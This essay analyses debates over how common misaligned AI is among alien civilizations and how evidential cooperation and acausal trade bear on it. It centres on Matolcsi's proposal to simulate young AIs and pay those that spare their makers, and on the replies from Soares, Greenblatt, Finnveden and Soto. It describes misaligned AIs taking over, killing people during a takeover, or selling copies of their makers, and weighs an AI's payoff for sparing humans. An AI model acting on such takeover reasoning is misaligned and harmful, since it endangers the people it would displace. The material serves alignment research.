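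Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) quotes Soares's point that someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success need not think that 20% of the branches starting from the present will succeed. Soares guessed that the result is already "grossly overdetermined". In a rough calculation, he imagined that success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, which would leave about one successful branch in 38 sextillion (38 followed by 21 zeros).

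Even if Soares is right, someone who gives Earth a 20% chance should still expect 20% of its branches to succeed, averaging over what they don't know. But the true fraction would almost certainly be close to zero or close to 100%, because nearly everything that decides the result would be the same in every branch.

Matolcsi's proposal depends on some civilizations succeeding in aligning their AI. Such a civilization would run convincing simulations of young AIs that have just taken over, and reward those that spare their makers. A misaligned AI on Earth would then have a reason to spare people, because it couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations. Matolcsi replied to Soares that the relevant figure is how often civilizations roughly like humanity's succeed, rather than the odds for branches starting now, and suggested the world of 200 years ago as a better starting point. The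 other civilizations need only be similar enough that their people would think of the same plan before knowing whether they would succeed.

The earlier two histories split, the fewer facts they share. The leading AI companies are the same in every branch that split off this morning, but 200 years ago it was still open which countries would industrialize first and whether they would be rivals. Across species, even the kind of mind that builds the AI varies, though the mathematics of learning and the basic difficulty of giving a machine the intended goals would remain shared. A 30% credence in an outcome for Earth is therefore compatible with that outcome having a share near 0% or 100% among the most recent branches and around 30% in the universe as a whole.

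*Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* describes a way to turn shared uncertainty into local uncertainty. In its deliberately unrealistic example, investing in AI research either raises the chance of catastrophe from 0% to 98% or lowers it from 98% to 0%, and nobody knows which. Deciding by an ordinary coin flip gives a 49% chance of catastrophe. Using a quantum event instead gives the same 49% on average, but the safe choice is made in half of the branches, so the probability that at least 40% of future worlds survive rises from 50% to 100%. This is an improvement only if one cares about how outcomes are spread across branches, not just about their average.

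### Whether humanity is typical

The premise that Earth is typical fails if people know something about humanity that should change its odds relative to other species, and Soares thinks they do. According to Matolcsi, he has told people that AI has at least a 90% chance of killing their children. Yet his "wild guess" is that one-third of technologically advanced aliens accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If he also puts the probability of AI takeover on Earth at 90%, applying that figure to every civilization would nearly triple his estimate of the misaligned share.

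Soares concedes that he has little argument for the one-third beyond a general sense that alignment is hard, but not that hard. He guesses that a fair number of species are smarter than humans, think more coherently or coordinate better by the time they reach human-level technology. A hive-mind species, for instance, would have no rivals to race against and could take its time. He thinks any of several separate advantages might make a species better equipped to solve alignment, and that all species have a strong interest in getting it right.

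These are mostly reasons to think the outcome depends on facts about each civilization. If no method of alignment could work, even a patient hive mind would fail unless it refrained from building the AI. Soares's guess therefore relies on his view that alignment is solvable, a fact that would be the same for every civilization. Someone less sure of that would have to include in their average worlds where even the best-equipped species fail.

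Soares also writes that he would be inclined to go below one-third if humanity, the only evolved species anyone has observed, did not seem so determined to destroy itself. He treats Earth as unusually self-destructive but still counts it as some evidence about other civilizations.

The firmer an estimate is, the less one case should move it. If someone initially guessed that 25% of alien civilizations fail, counting Earth as a failure would raise that estimate. If they held the guess as firmly as if they had seen two failures in eight civilizations, adding Earth would give 3/9, or 33%. If they held it only as firmly as if they had seen two civilizations, equivalent to half a failure in two, adding Earth would give 1.5/3, or 50%. Both calculations exaggerate the evidence, because Earth's transition isn't over and Soares was reacting to a forecast of failure.

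Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) instead assumes that humanity is ordinary unless shown otherwise. It considers whether humanity's descendants would create about as much value per unit of resources as other spacefaring civilizations would, and gives two reasons to expect similar value. Forecasts of the far future may be too uncertain for known differences between species to change them much. Spacefaring civilizations may also be rare and hard to create, so that only species with a narrow range of traits create them.

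The second reason could apply to alignment as well. Riché quotes an exchange in which Simon Knutsson suggested that a species must learn to cooperate to settle space, since endless fighting would prevent it. Brian Tomasik answered that authoritarian rule or fierce loyalty within groups might also stop the fighting. If Knutsson is right, species that reach an AI transition would have similar abilities to coordinate, and Earth would be a better guide to them. If Tomasik is right, they might reach that point with very different institutions, some much better than Earth's at slowing a dangerous project and others much worse.

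In *Decision-Relevance of worlds and ADT implementations*, another post in the series, Riché compares only the people who most influence what their civilization becomes. On Earth, these might be the ten most influential people in AI or the top ten thousand. Riché expects the traits of such people to vary less across civilizations than those of average members, because they have all gone through similar selection. Even two otherwise very different species might therefore have similar leaders during their transitions.

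The evidence on either side is thin. Anthony DiGiovanni, in a 2021 passage that Riché quotes, observes that the data consist of a single species. He sees hope in the fact that humans have gradually extended moral concern from their tribes to other people and partly to animals, but he also points to genocide, factory farming and a level of planned aggression unique among primates. These traits are more relevant to what a civilization would do with obedient AI than to whether it would keep control of its AI, since how kind a species is need not determine how careful it is.

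Typicality can also fail at a later stage, because the agents who matter for evidential cooperation are those whose choices correlate with one's own, and they may not represent everyone else. Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* raises a version of this problem about values. Assuming that the agents most like oneself have roughly the same values as all other potential cooperators requires assuming that what makes agents decide alike has little to do with what gives them their values. Buhler is highly skeptical of the latter assumption.

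The same concern applies to the misaligned share. Suppose that 30% of civilizations are misaligned, and that decisions on Earth correlate with those of half of the other civilizations but only a tenth of the misaligned ones. The misaligned share among correlated civilizations is then

(30% × 10%) / (30% × 10% + 70% × 50%) = 8%

### Counting civilizations or weighing their resources

A share can be a fraction of civilizations or of the resources they control. For trade, resources are usually the more useful measure, since a civilization that holds a thousand galaxies can offer more than one that never left its solar system.

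The two measures agree only if misaligned civilizations are as rich on average as the rest. Suppose they hold 1.5 times as much each. A 30% share by count then becomes

(0.3 × 1.5) / (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 39%

by resources. If they hold only half as much as the others, it becomes 18%.

The size of this correction also depends on the kind of uncertainty. If the share by count is known to be 30%, the share by resources is 39%. If all the uncertainty is shared, misaligned AI controls either everything or nothing, so the expected share by resources stays at 30% however rich the misaligned civilizations are. Under the Beta distribution, it is about 36%.

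Published work gives few grounds for choosing a ratio such as 1.5. Misaligned AIs might start expanding sooner because they wouldn't stop to protect anyone or settle moral questions first, but on Matolcsi's figures a few centuries of caution would hardly matter. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts only about one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of reach. Allowing for rival aliens who would take some of the space, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million a year. At that rate, an aligned civilization would have to wait about 33 million years to lose a third of its resources, which is the loss a ratio of 1.5 implies.

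A large difference would have to come from something else, such as how many misaligned AIs try to expand at all. Riché suggests that developers could give early AI systems an active preference against colonizing space and remove it later if alignment succeeds. If alignment failed but the preference survived, the misaligned AI would not spread into space. Civilizations that took this precaution would lower the misaligned share by resources but not by count.

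Soares's figures may show a difference in the other direction. He gave an 80% chance that a humanity without superintelligence would lose its region of space, with 30 percentage points for misaligned AI built by aliens and 50 for evolved aliens. The AI's share of that 80% is 37.5%, slightly more than his one-third. Taken literally, this would mean that each misaligned civilization controls about 1.2 times as much space as each of the others. The numbers are rough, so the gap may well come from rounding.

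### Weighting the possible universes

All the averages so far took the probability of each possible universe as given. Some theories hold that those probabilities should depend on how many observers each universe contains, because people can find themselves only in universes where someone like them exists. Under the self-indication assumption, for example, universes with more observers in one's own position are more probable.

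Riché treats such rules as different ways of weighting possible worlds when someone makes a choice. A world's weight is the product of its likelihood, the stakes in the part of it that the choice directly affects, and the extent to which other agents there make the same choice. Riché finds that earlier researchers on the density of spacefaring civilizations used different weights. Finnveden (2019) and Olson (2020) weighted worlds by the number of exact copies of the person deciding, which is close to the self-indication assumption. Cook (2022) weighted them by the resources that the copies' descendants would acquire.

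An invented case shows why the choice matters. Suppose two universes are equally likely. One holds 10 civilizations, 20% of them misaligned, and the other holds 100, of which 40% are misaligned. With equal weights the expected share is 30%. If each universe counts in proportion to its civilizations, the result is

(10 × 20% + 100 × 40%) / 110 = 38%

If the crowded universe has no more space than the other, each of its civilizations gets a tenth as much. Weighting by resources then makes the two universes count equally again, and the expected share returns to 30%.

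Two facts about Earth complicate the weighting. People see no aliens, and a crowded universe has fewer places where that is true, so Riché expects exact copies of humanity to be a smaller fraction of all civilizations there. Soares considers when humanity arrived. If expanding civilizations eventually take all the available space, new species can appear only before that happens, so they should appear early in cosmic history. Life on Earth does seem early to him, perhaps within a billion years of when life first became feasible. He considers this weak to moderate evidence that intelligent life arises readily, with the nearest aliens probably more than 100 million light-years away.

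Soares's argument makes it more likely that there are many other civilizations, but it isn't evidence about what share of them are misaligned. It would still raise the expected share in the invented case, because civilizations there happen to fail more often in the crowded universe. If crowded and empty universes had the same misaligned share, none of these weightings would change the expected share.

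## How estimates about other civilizations use the split

Few published estimates about distant civilizations use the odds of misalignment as an input, and three are explicit enough to test. The first covers how much ECL raises the value of helping strangers, and the second compares kinds of AI safety work. The third comes from a dispute over whether civilizations that succeed with AI could compensate misaligned AIs elsewhere for sparing their makers.

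The tests below vary the odds of misalignment across the published range. The low end is Bentham's Bulldog's estimate, which comes to about 3% after excluding futures in which nobody builds superintelligent agents. The high end is the 90% that Soares has given people for Earth. Alexander, Christiano and Shlegeris gave figures between 20% and 35%. Using these numbers as shares of all civilizations assumes that Earth is typical.

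### Finnveden's multiplier

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden considers efforts to make a misaligned AI treat distant civilizations better, such as training it in ways that avoid spite or preventing rash early decisions. These efforts help agents with many different values, and he asks how much more they are worth to someone who accepts ECL.

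In his model, people on Earth can either benefit their own values by x units or benefit the values of one randomly chosen civilization by 1 unit. The overlap between Earth's values and those of civilization i is v(i), a number from 0 to 1. At an overlap of 0.5, people on Earth care half as much about a benefit to that civilization's values as about the same benefit to their own. The average overlap across all civilizations is f. Without ECL, helping a random civilization is therefore worth f, and people should choose it if f exceeds x.

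ECL adds the evidence that Earth's choice provides about other choices. Let c(i) be the extra probability that civilization i makes the matching choice if Earth does. If Earth favors its own values, each civilization becomes more likely to favor its own, which is worth x × v(i) to Earth. If Earth helps at random, each civilization becomes more likely to do the same, which is worth f. Helping at random is now better if

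f × (sum of all c(i)) > x × (sum of all c(i) × v(i))

ECL has therefore multiplied the worth of helping a random civilization by

(sum of all c(i)) / (sum of all c(i) × v(i))

To put numbers on this, Finnveden defines two averages. The average correlation with other civilizations, weighted by how much their values overlap with Earth's, is a. The same average weighted by the lack of overlap, 1 − v(i), is b. With N civilizations, the lower sum equals N × a × f, and the upper one equals N × a × f + N × b × (1 − f). Dividing gives

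multiplier = 1 + (b/a) × (1 − f)/f

Only the ratio of b to a matters. If every correlation were half as strong, the multiplier would stay the same.

For f, Finnveden gives a one-third chance that he would end up with simple values, such as a form of hedonism, which a third of the relevant evolved civilizations might share. He gives a two-thirds chance to complex values, with an overlap of only 10%. The average is about 18%. For b/a he felt "pretty clueless" and guessed one-third. The result is

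1 + (1/3) × (0.82/0.18) = 2.5

The worth of helping a random civilization rises from 18% to about 45% of the worth of helping one's own values. Finnveden called his inputs terrible and suspected that with more thought he would arrive at a multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

The multiplier is 1.7 if his values turn out to be simple and 4 if they turn out to be complex. It is lower for simple values because an extra reason to help distant civilizations adds less for someone who already cares about them. The correlation ratio has a larger effect, with the multiplier rising from 1.5 at b/a = 0.1 to 5.6 at b/a = 1. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden gives one argument for a high ratio and one for a low ratio. The case for ECL is much the same whatever one's values are, which suggests a ratio near 1. But a person's choice may be evidence mainly about especially similar people, and shared values may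 be part of that similarity. For humans with different values, he estimated a ratio of at least 10%. A commenter on the later post pointed out that one of the works he cites on this question argues only for acting as if one's choices correlate with those of agents who aren't exact copies. Those agents may still share one's values, so the argument gives no reason for a high ratio.

The model also assumes that other civilizations face a similar choice, with similar gains on each side. Civilizations that care only about their own surroundings have no reason to follow ECL, so their c(i) is zero and they drop out of the formula.

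### When misaligned AIs join the sum

Finnveden at first treats misaligned AIs like those inward-looking civilizations, with no correlation to human choices, so the multiplier doesn't depend on the misaligned share. He then argues that including the AIs would at most double the value of helping distant civilizations, for two reasons. He doesn't expect AI-controlled civilizations to be much more numerous than those whose values come from evolved species. He also finds the case for cooperating with AIs weaker, because their minds and the decisions they face probably differ more from humanity's.

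The first reason amounts to a claim that the misaligned share is not much above 50%. If the share is m, the whole group of civilizations is 1/(1 − m) times as large as the evolved part. Suppose AIs have no values in common with Earth and correlate with human choices r times as strongly as evolved civilizations do. Including them then increases the multiplier by a further factor of

1 + r × m/(1 − m)

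which equals 1/(1 − m) if r is 1.

| Misaligned share | AIs correlate equally | Half as strongly | A tenth as strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 20 | 10.5 | 2.9 |

Finnveden's limit holds for any share up to 50%, which covers most published estimates. It also holds for Soares's guess that a third of advanced alien species lose control to misaligned AI, where the factor is at most 1.5. At a 90% share, the limit holds only if AIs correlate at most one-ninth as strongly as evolved civilizations do. Finnveden acknowledges that, on reflection, he might find cooperation with misaligned AIs just as reasonable as with evolved civilizations. The first column would then apply, and a 90% share would give a factor five times his limit.

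The large factors in that column have less effect than their size suggests, because they multiply a lower base. If 90% of the possible recipients are AIs with no values in common with Earth, the average overlap falls from 18% to 1.8%. Multiplying by 2.5 and then by 10 brings the worth of helping a random civilization back to 45%, the same as without any misaligned AIs. If the AIs don't correlate with humans at all, it stays at 4.5%. With a 25% share of misaligned AIs, the two figures are 45% and 34%. The misaligned share therefore reduces the worth of helping at random only to the extent that AIs reason differently from people.

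Finnveden deliberately leaves out how valuable these efforts were before considering ECL. Work on the behavior of misaligned AI is useful only if Earth's AI is misaligned, so that value is about 30 times as high at a 90% risk of misalignment as at 3%. The probability of misalignment on Earth affects the decision to do this work much more directly than the share of other civilizations with misaligned AI.

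### Soto's equation

*Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* (Soto 2024) includes that probability. Its model compares alignment work with work on cooperative AI, which tries to make AIs better at reaching agreements with agents that have other goals. The basic version of the model describes only the AIs that end up in control. ECL concerns the choices of the civilizations that build them, so Soto needs a way to get from the AIs to those choices.

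Let F be the share of AIs with Earth's values and c the share of civilizations with those values. Soto assumes that every civilization has the same chance p of aligning its AI as Earth has. Among civilizations that share Earth's values, a fraction p produce an AI with those values. Among the others, a fraction 1 − p end up with a misaligned AI, which might by luck have Earth's values after all. Soto sets the chance of such luck at F, the share of Earth's values among AIs in general. This gives

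F = c × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p) × F

and, solving for c,

c = p × F / (p − (1 − p) × F)

If 5% of AIs have Earth's values (F = 5%), c is 5.1% at p = 70%, 9.1% at p = 10%, and 100% at p = 5%. The formula gives meaningless results whenever p is lower than F, such as −25% at p = 4%.

The breakdown comes from Soto's simplification that misaligned AIs can acquire Earth's values by luck only when their makers have other values. Allowing this for both groups of makers adds a term, c × (1 − p) × F, to the right-hand side, and the equation then reduces to c = F, whatever p is. Soto also mentions the opposite possibility, that training almost never produces values like Earth's by accident. If it never does, c = F/p.

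| Chance of aligning AI | Soto's equation | Both groups equally lucky | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 5.0% | 5% | 5.2% |
| 70% | 5.1% | 5% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% |

At a 10% chance of alignment, the share of civilizations with Earth's values could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on how misaligned AIs are assumed to get their values. At 70% or more, this assumption hardly matters. Soto's equation does not fail even at the pessimistic end of the published range, but this result uses F = 5%, which is only an example, and a higher F would bring the equation closer to failing.

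Soto then adds the evidence that Earth's work provides about work elsewhere. For efforts to make misaligned AIs more cooperative, the addition is proportional to

(1 − p) × [c × α + (1 − c) × (1 − F) × β]

Here α is the extra probability that a civilization with Earth's values does the same work if Earth does, and β is the corresponding probability for other civilizations. The factor 1 − p appears because the work has no effect where the AI turns out aligned. With α and β equal and F at 5%, lowering p from 97% to 10% makes the addition 30 times as large. Lowering p from 80% to 65%, the range from Alexander's estimate to Shlegeris's if every outcome other than takeover counts as alignment, makes it only 1.75 times as large. Correlation can easily have a larger effect than that. If p stays at 70% but β falls from α to zero, the addition shrinks by a factor of 19.

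Soto makes a further correction because choosing one kind of work is also evidence that similar groups are neglecting the alternatives. Soto compares three kinds of work, and for each unit of evidence in favor of one, subtracts half a unit from each of the others. Even small correlations decided the comparison in many cases, although Soto had expected them to have more influence. In more complex versions of the model, strong opinions about how AIs form values could change the conclusions drastically. With even moderately wide uncertainty, cooperation work remained competitive with alignment work. Soto considered the estimates of how much different outcomes are worth and how often bargaining succeeds to be among the least grounded parts of the basic model.

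### Paying misaligned AIs to spare their makers

Matolcsi and Soares disagree about a kind of insurance, Matolcsi's plan to reward simulated AIs that spare their makers. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a simulated AI earns ten planets in the real universe if it keeps the peace, leaves people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and makes this commitment binding before it is clever enough to detect the simulation.

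An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible then loses one planet by sparing people if it is in the real world, and gains ten if it is in a simulation. Sparing them therefore benefits it on average if it thinks the chance of being simulated is above 1/11, or about 9%. It may lose more than one planet in the real world, because an AI that protects the Earth's environment will expand into space more slowly. Matolcsi's upper estimate is that a year's delay would lose one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe, which is what 80 people would own if it were divided equally among the eight billion alive today.

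Soares argued that an AI that cares about the whole universe has no reason to care how many of its copies are in simulations, but might be swayed by the resources humanity offers in return for being spared. By his test, if humanity survives in one Xth of reality and offers one Yth of what it controls there, the offer is worthwhile only if 1/(X × Y) exceeds the share of resources the AI gives up by sparing people. Ryan Greenblatt conservatively assumed that evolved life ends up with 1% of all resources and offers a millionth of that. The offer is then one part in a hundred million, which equals Matolcsi's highest estimate of the share lost to a year's delay. Greenblatt himself guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources, but he thought even a thousandth would probably be enough.

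The table applies Soares's test to a one-year delay, using Matolcsi's figure for what that delay would lose. The test is slightly too strict when most civilizations succeed, because fewer of them then need rescuing.

| Aligned share | What survivors must pay |
|---|---|
| 97% | 1 part in 97 million |
| 70% | 1 part in 70 million |
| 65% | 1 part in 65 million |
| 10% | 1 part in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 part in a million |
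| 0.1% | 1 part in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | More than they have |

Nobody who would give one part in 70 million would refuse to give one part in 65 million, so the second digit of the aligned share doesn't matter here, but its order of magnitude can be decisive. Matolcsi thought survivors would readily give one part in ten million, which is enough if at least 10% of civilizations succeed. Greenblatt's figure of one part in a million is enough if at least 1% do. Every published estimate in the range above meets both thresholds, although Soares's 90% leaves exactly the 10% that the first requires.

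Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, also concluded that humanity's share should be proportional to its chance of success, but by a different argument. He argued that an AI that wins could cancel out the simulations humans run by running its own, in which young AIs pursue their goals undisturbed. Since the AI controls more resources, it could run more of them. Bushnaq instead expected an ordinary bargain, in which the side with a small chance of winning gets a correspondingly small share. That share might keep humanity alive for a billion years or only for one. Greenblatt agreed about the proportion but thought a very small share would be enough.

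### Who would be left to pay

The insurance matters only if Earth fails, so the relevant figure is the share of other civilizations that succeed given that Earth fails. Under the Beta distribution used earlier, a failure on Earth lowers the expected aligned share elsewhere from 70% to 47%, which hardly changes the price of the insurance. But if the uncertainty is entirely shared, Earth's failure means that every other civilization has failed too, so none can pay.

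Soares's main objection was that the people most willing to rescue a particular population would be scarce. They would be other versions of the same people, in branches of history that split off recently, and he thought nearly all of those branches fail if Earth does. Branches that split off long ago may contain more survivors, but those survivors have many more failed populations to rescue and less attachment to any one of them. Soares was willing to assume that evolved life in general keeps about 1% of the universe, but he doubted that humanity would survive in even 1% of the branches from the last 12,000 years or so if Earth fails.

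Matolcsi read Soares's figure of 2^-75, the odds of 75 lucky quantum events in a row, as an estimate of humanity's chance of success and found it absurdly low. Soares explained that it was a threshold. If fewer than that fraction of branches survive, the survivors can't buy a single star for the others even by spending everything they have.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt then argued that the true fraction must be far higher if Soares's own work is worthwhile. Tiny chance events determine who is born. If the probability of AI takeover would be one in ten billion higher without Soares, then chance events since about the time of his conception can change humanity's odds by at least that much, which is nearly four trillion times the threshold of 2^-75. By the same reasoning, one more week of his work, which might depend on whether he catches a cold, would lower the probability of takeover by about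 one in ten trillion. Matolcsi wrote that someone who believed 50 years of luck could not change the odds by more than 2^-75 would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

Soares replied that he works on the problem because he doesn't know whether Earth is doomed, and his choices matter in the worlds where it isn't. He agreed that 75 lucky events starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough to save even a world that is now doomed. He guessed that it would take more if they started today, but he wasn't sure. The argument against 2^-75 is convincing over decades, but it doesn't establish that survivors would have enough to trade for the insurance. Greenblatt conceded that trade would be difficult if only one branch in ten billion survived. By Soares's test, those survivors could give away everything and cover only a hundredth of the loss from a year's delay.

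### A pool of strangers

Greenblatt answered by including other species. Civilizations that don't yet know how their own AI transition will end could all adopt a policy that those that succeed will spend resources on behalf of those that fail. He thought that even in the worst tenth of the worlds where Earth fails, more than 0.1% of civilizations in a position like Earth's would keep control, and they could do this for the rest.

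Soares restated the proposal with a one-in-a-thousand survival rate. Survivors spend a millionth of their resources, only a thousandth of the civilizations survive, and the AIs demand a thousand times what the favor costs them. Each failed civilization then receives

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 part in a trillion

of the universe. That could still be about a billion stars, but at Matolcsi's price it would pay for less than an hour of delay. Without the thousandfold markup, it would pay for about five weeks, slightly more than the month that Greenblatt considers the likely upper limit. At a survival rate this low, whether the rescue works depends on how good a deal the AIs insist on.

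Soares also doubted that the pool would form. Highly competent civilizations could see that they were unlikely to need rescuing, so they would refuse to share a policy with careless ones, just as nobody shares cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumor. The smoker has to rely on charity. Greenblatt replied that people could have joined at age ten, before anyone had started smoking. He argued that the pool doesn't need members far more competent than humanity, because civilizations that look equally competent beforehand will still have different outcomes. Soares thought there was a decent chance that their failures would be so correlated that hardly any of the pool would survive.

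Soares withdrew one objection entirely. He had argued that survivors could not work out which AIs exist elsewhere, and would waste nearly all their payments on imaginary ones. While they were negotiating a bet on this, Matolcsi convinced him that survivors could find a nearby evolved species that was about to lose control of its AI, and make a deal with that AI. Soares then accepted that the share of aliens who would pay because of such an agreement is "not vanishingly small". He still found it more natural to imagine a misaligned AI that keeps copies of its makers and sells them to passing aliens, who might have strange rather than kind plans for them.

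### Whether survivors would keep the bargain

A civilization with enough resources to make the exchange may decide not to. Matolcsi acknowledged that the exchange is a bad deal for anyone who cares only about the total amount of good in the universe, since it gives up ten planets to save one. He wanted people to commit now because he worried that his future self would lose interest once his friends were safe. Wei Dai, a commenter, doubted that such a promise could bind anyone, and compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honor a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his money that way. Dai thought this comparison understated the sacrifice, since extra resources might remain just as valuable to people who use them directly for their deepest goals. Buck Shlegeris advised against committing before people understand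 acausal trade better.

The AI may also refuse. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* suggests that it might dismiss arguments about simulations, want something so abhorrent that no decent civilization would provide it, or kill large numbers of people during the takeover because that was the fastest way to win. After reading the debate, James Faville estimated a 30% chance that some form of insurance would save a substantial part of humanity from misaligned AI if nothing requiring fewer resources did. Such a rescue would not lower the misaligned share, because the survivors would still live in a civilization that a misaligned AI controls.

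### Which inputs matter most

The table shows how much each result changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed. The overlap row uses Finnveden's two cases, simple and complex values.

| Input | Range | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | Nothing to a millionth | Insurance | From no rescue to a year's delay, if at least 1% succeed |
| Correlation with civilizations that have other values | None to full | Soto's addition for cooperative AI | 19-fold |
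| The same | None to full | Finnveden's multiplier | 5.6-fold |
| Risk of misalignment | 3% to 90% | Soto's addition | 30-fold |
| The same | 20% to 35% | Soto's addition | 1.75-fold |
| Misaligned share | 3% to 90% | Worth of helping a random civilization, if AIs don't correlate with people | 10-fold |
| The same | 20% to 35% | The same | 1.2-fold |
| Overlap of values | 10% to 33% | Finnveden's multiplier | 2.4-fold |

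Willingness to trade ranks first because it could plausibly be zero, and no aligned share can make up for that. Correlation ranks second because it changes the results severalfold, even within the ranges that Finnveden and Soto take seriously, and nobody has measured it. If causal decision theorists are right to ignore such correlations, ECL has no effect.

How much the split matters depends on whose views one accepts. For a reader undecided between Bentham's Bulldog and Soares, it matters about as much as correlation and more than the overlap of values. For a reader choosing among Alexander, Christiano and Shlegeris, it matters least of the three, and a better estimate of how many alien species share human values would improve the answer more than a more precise probability of takeover.
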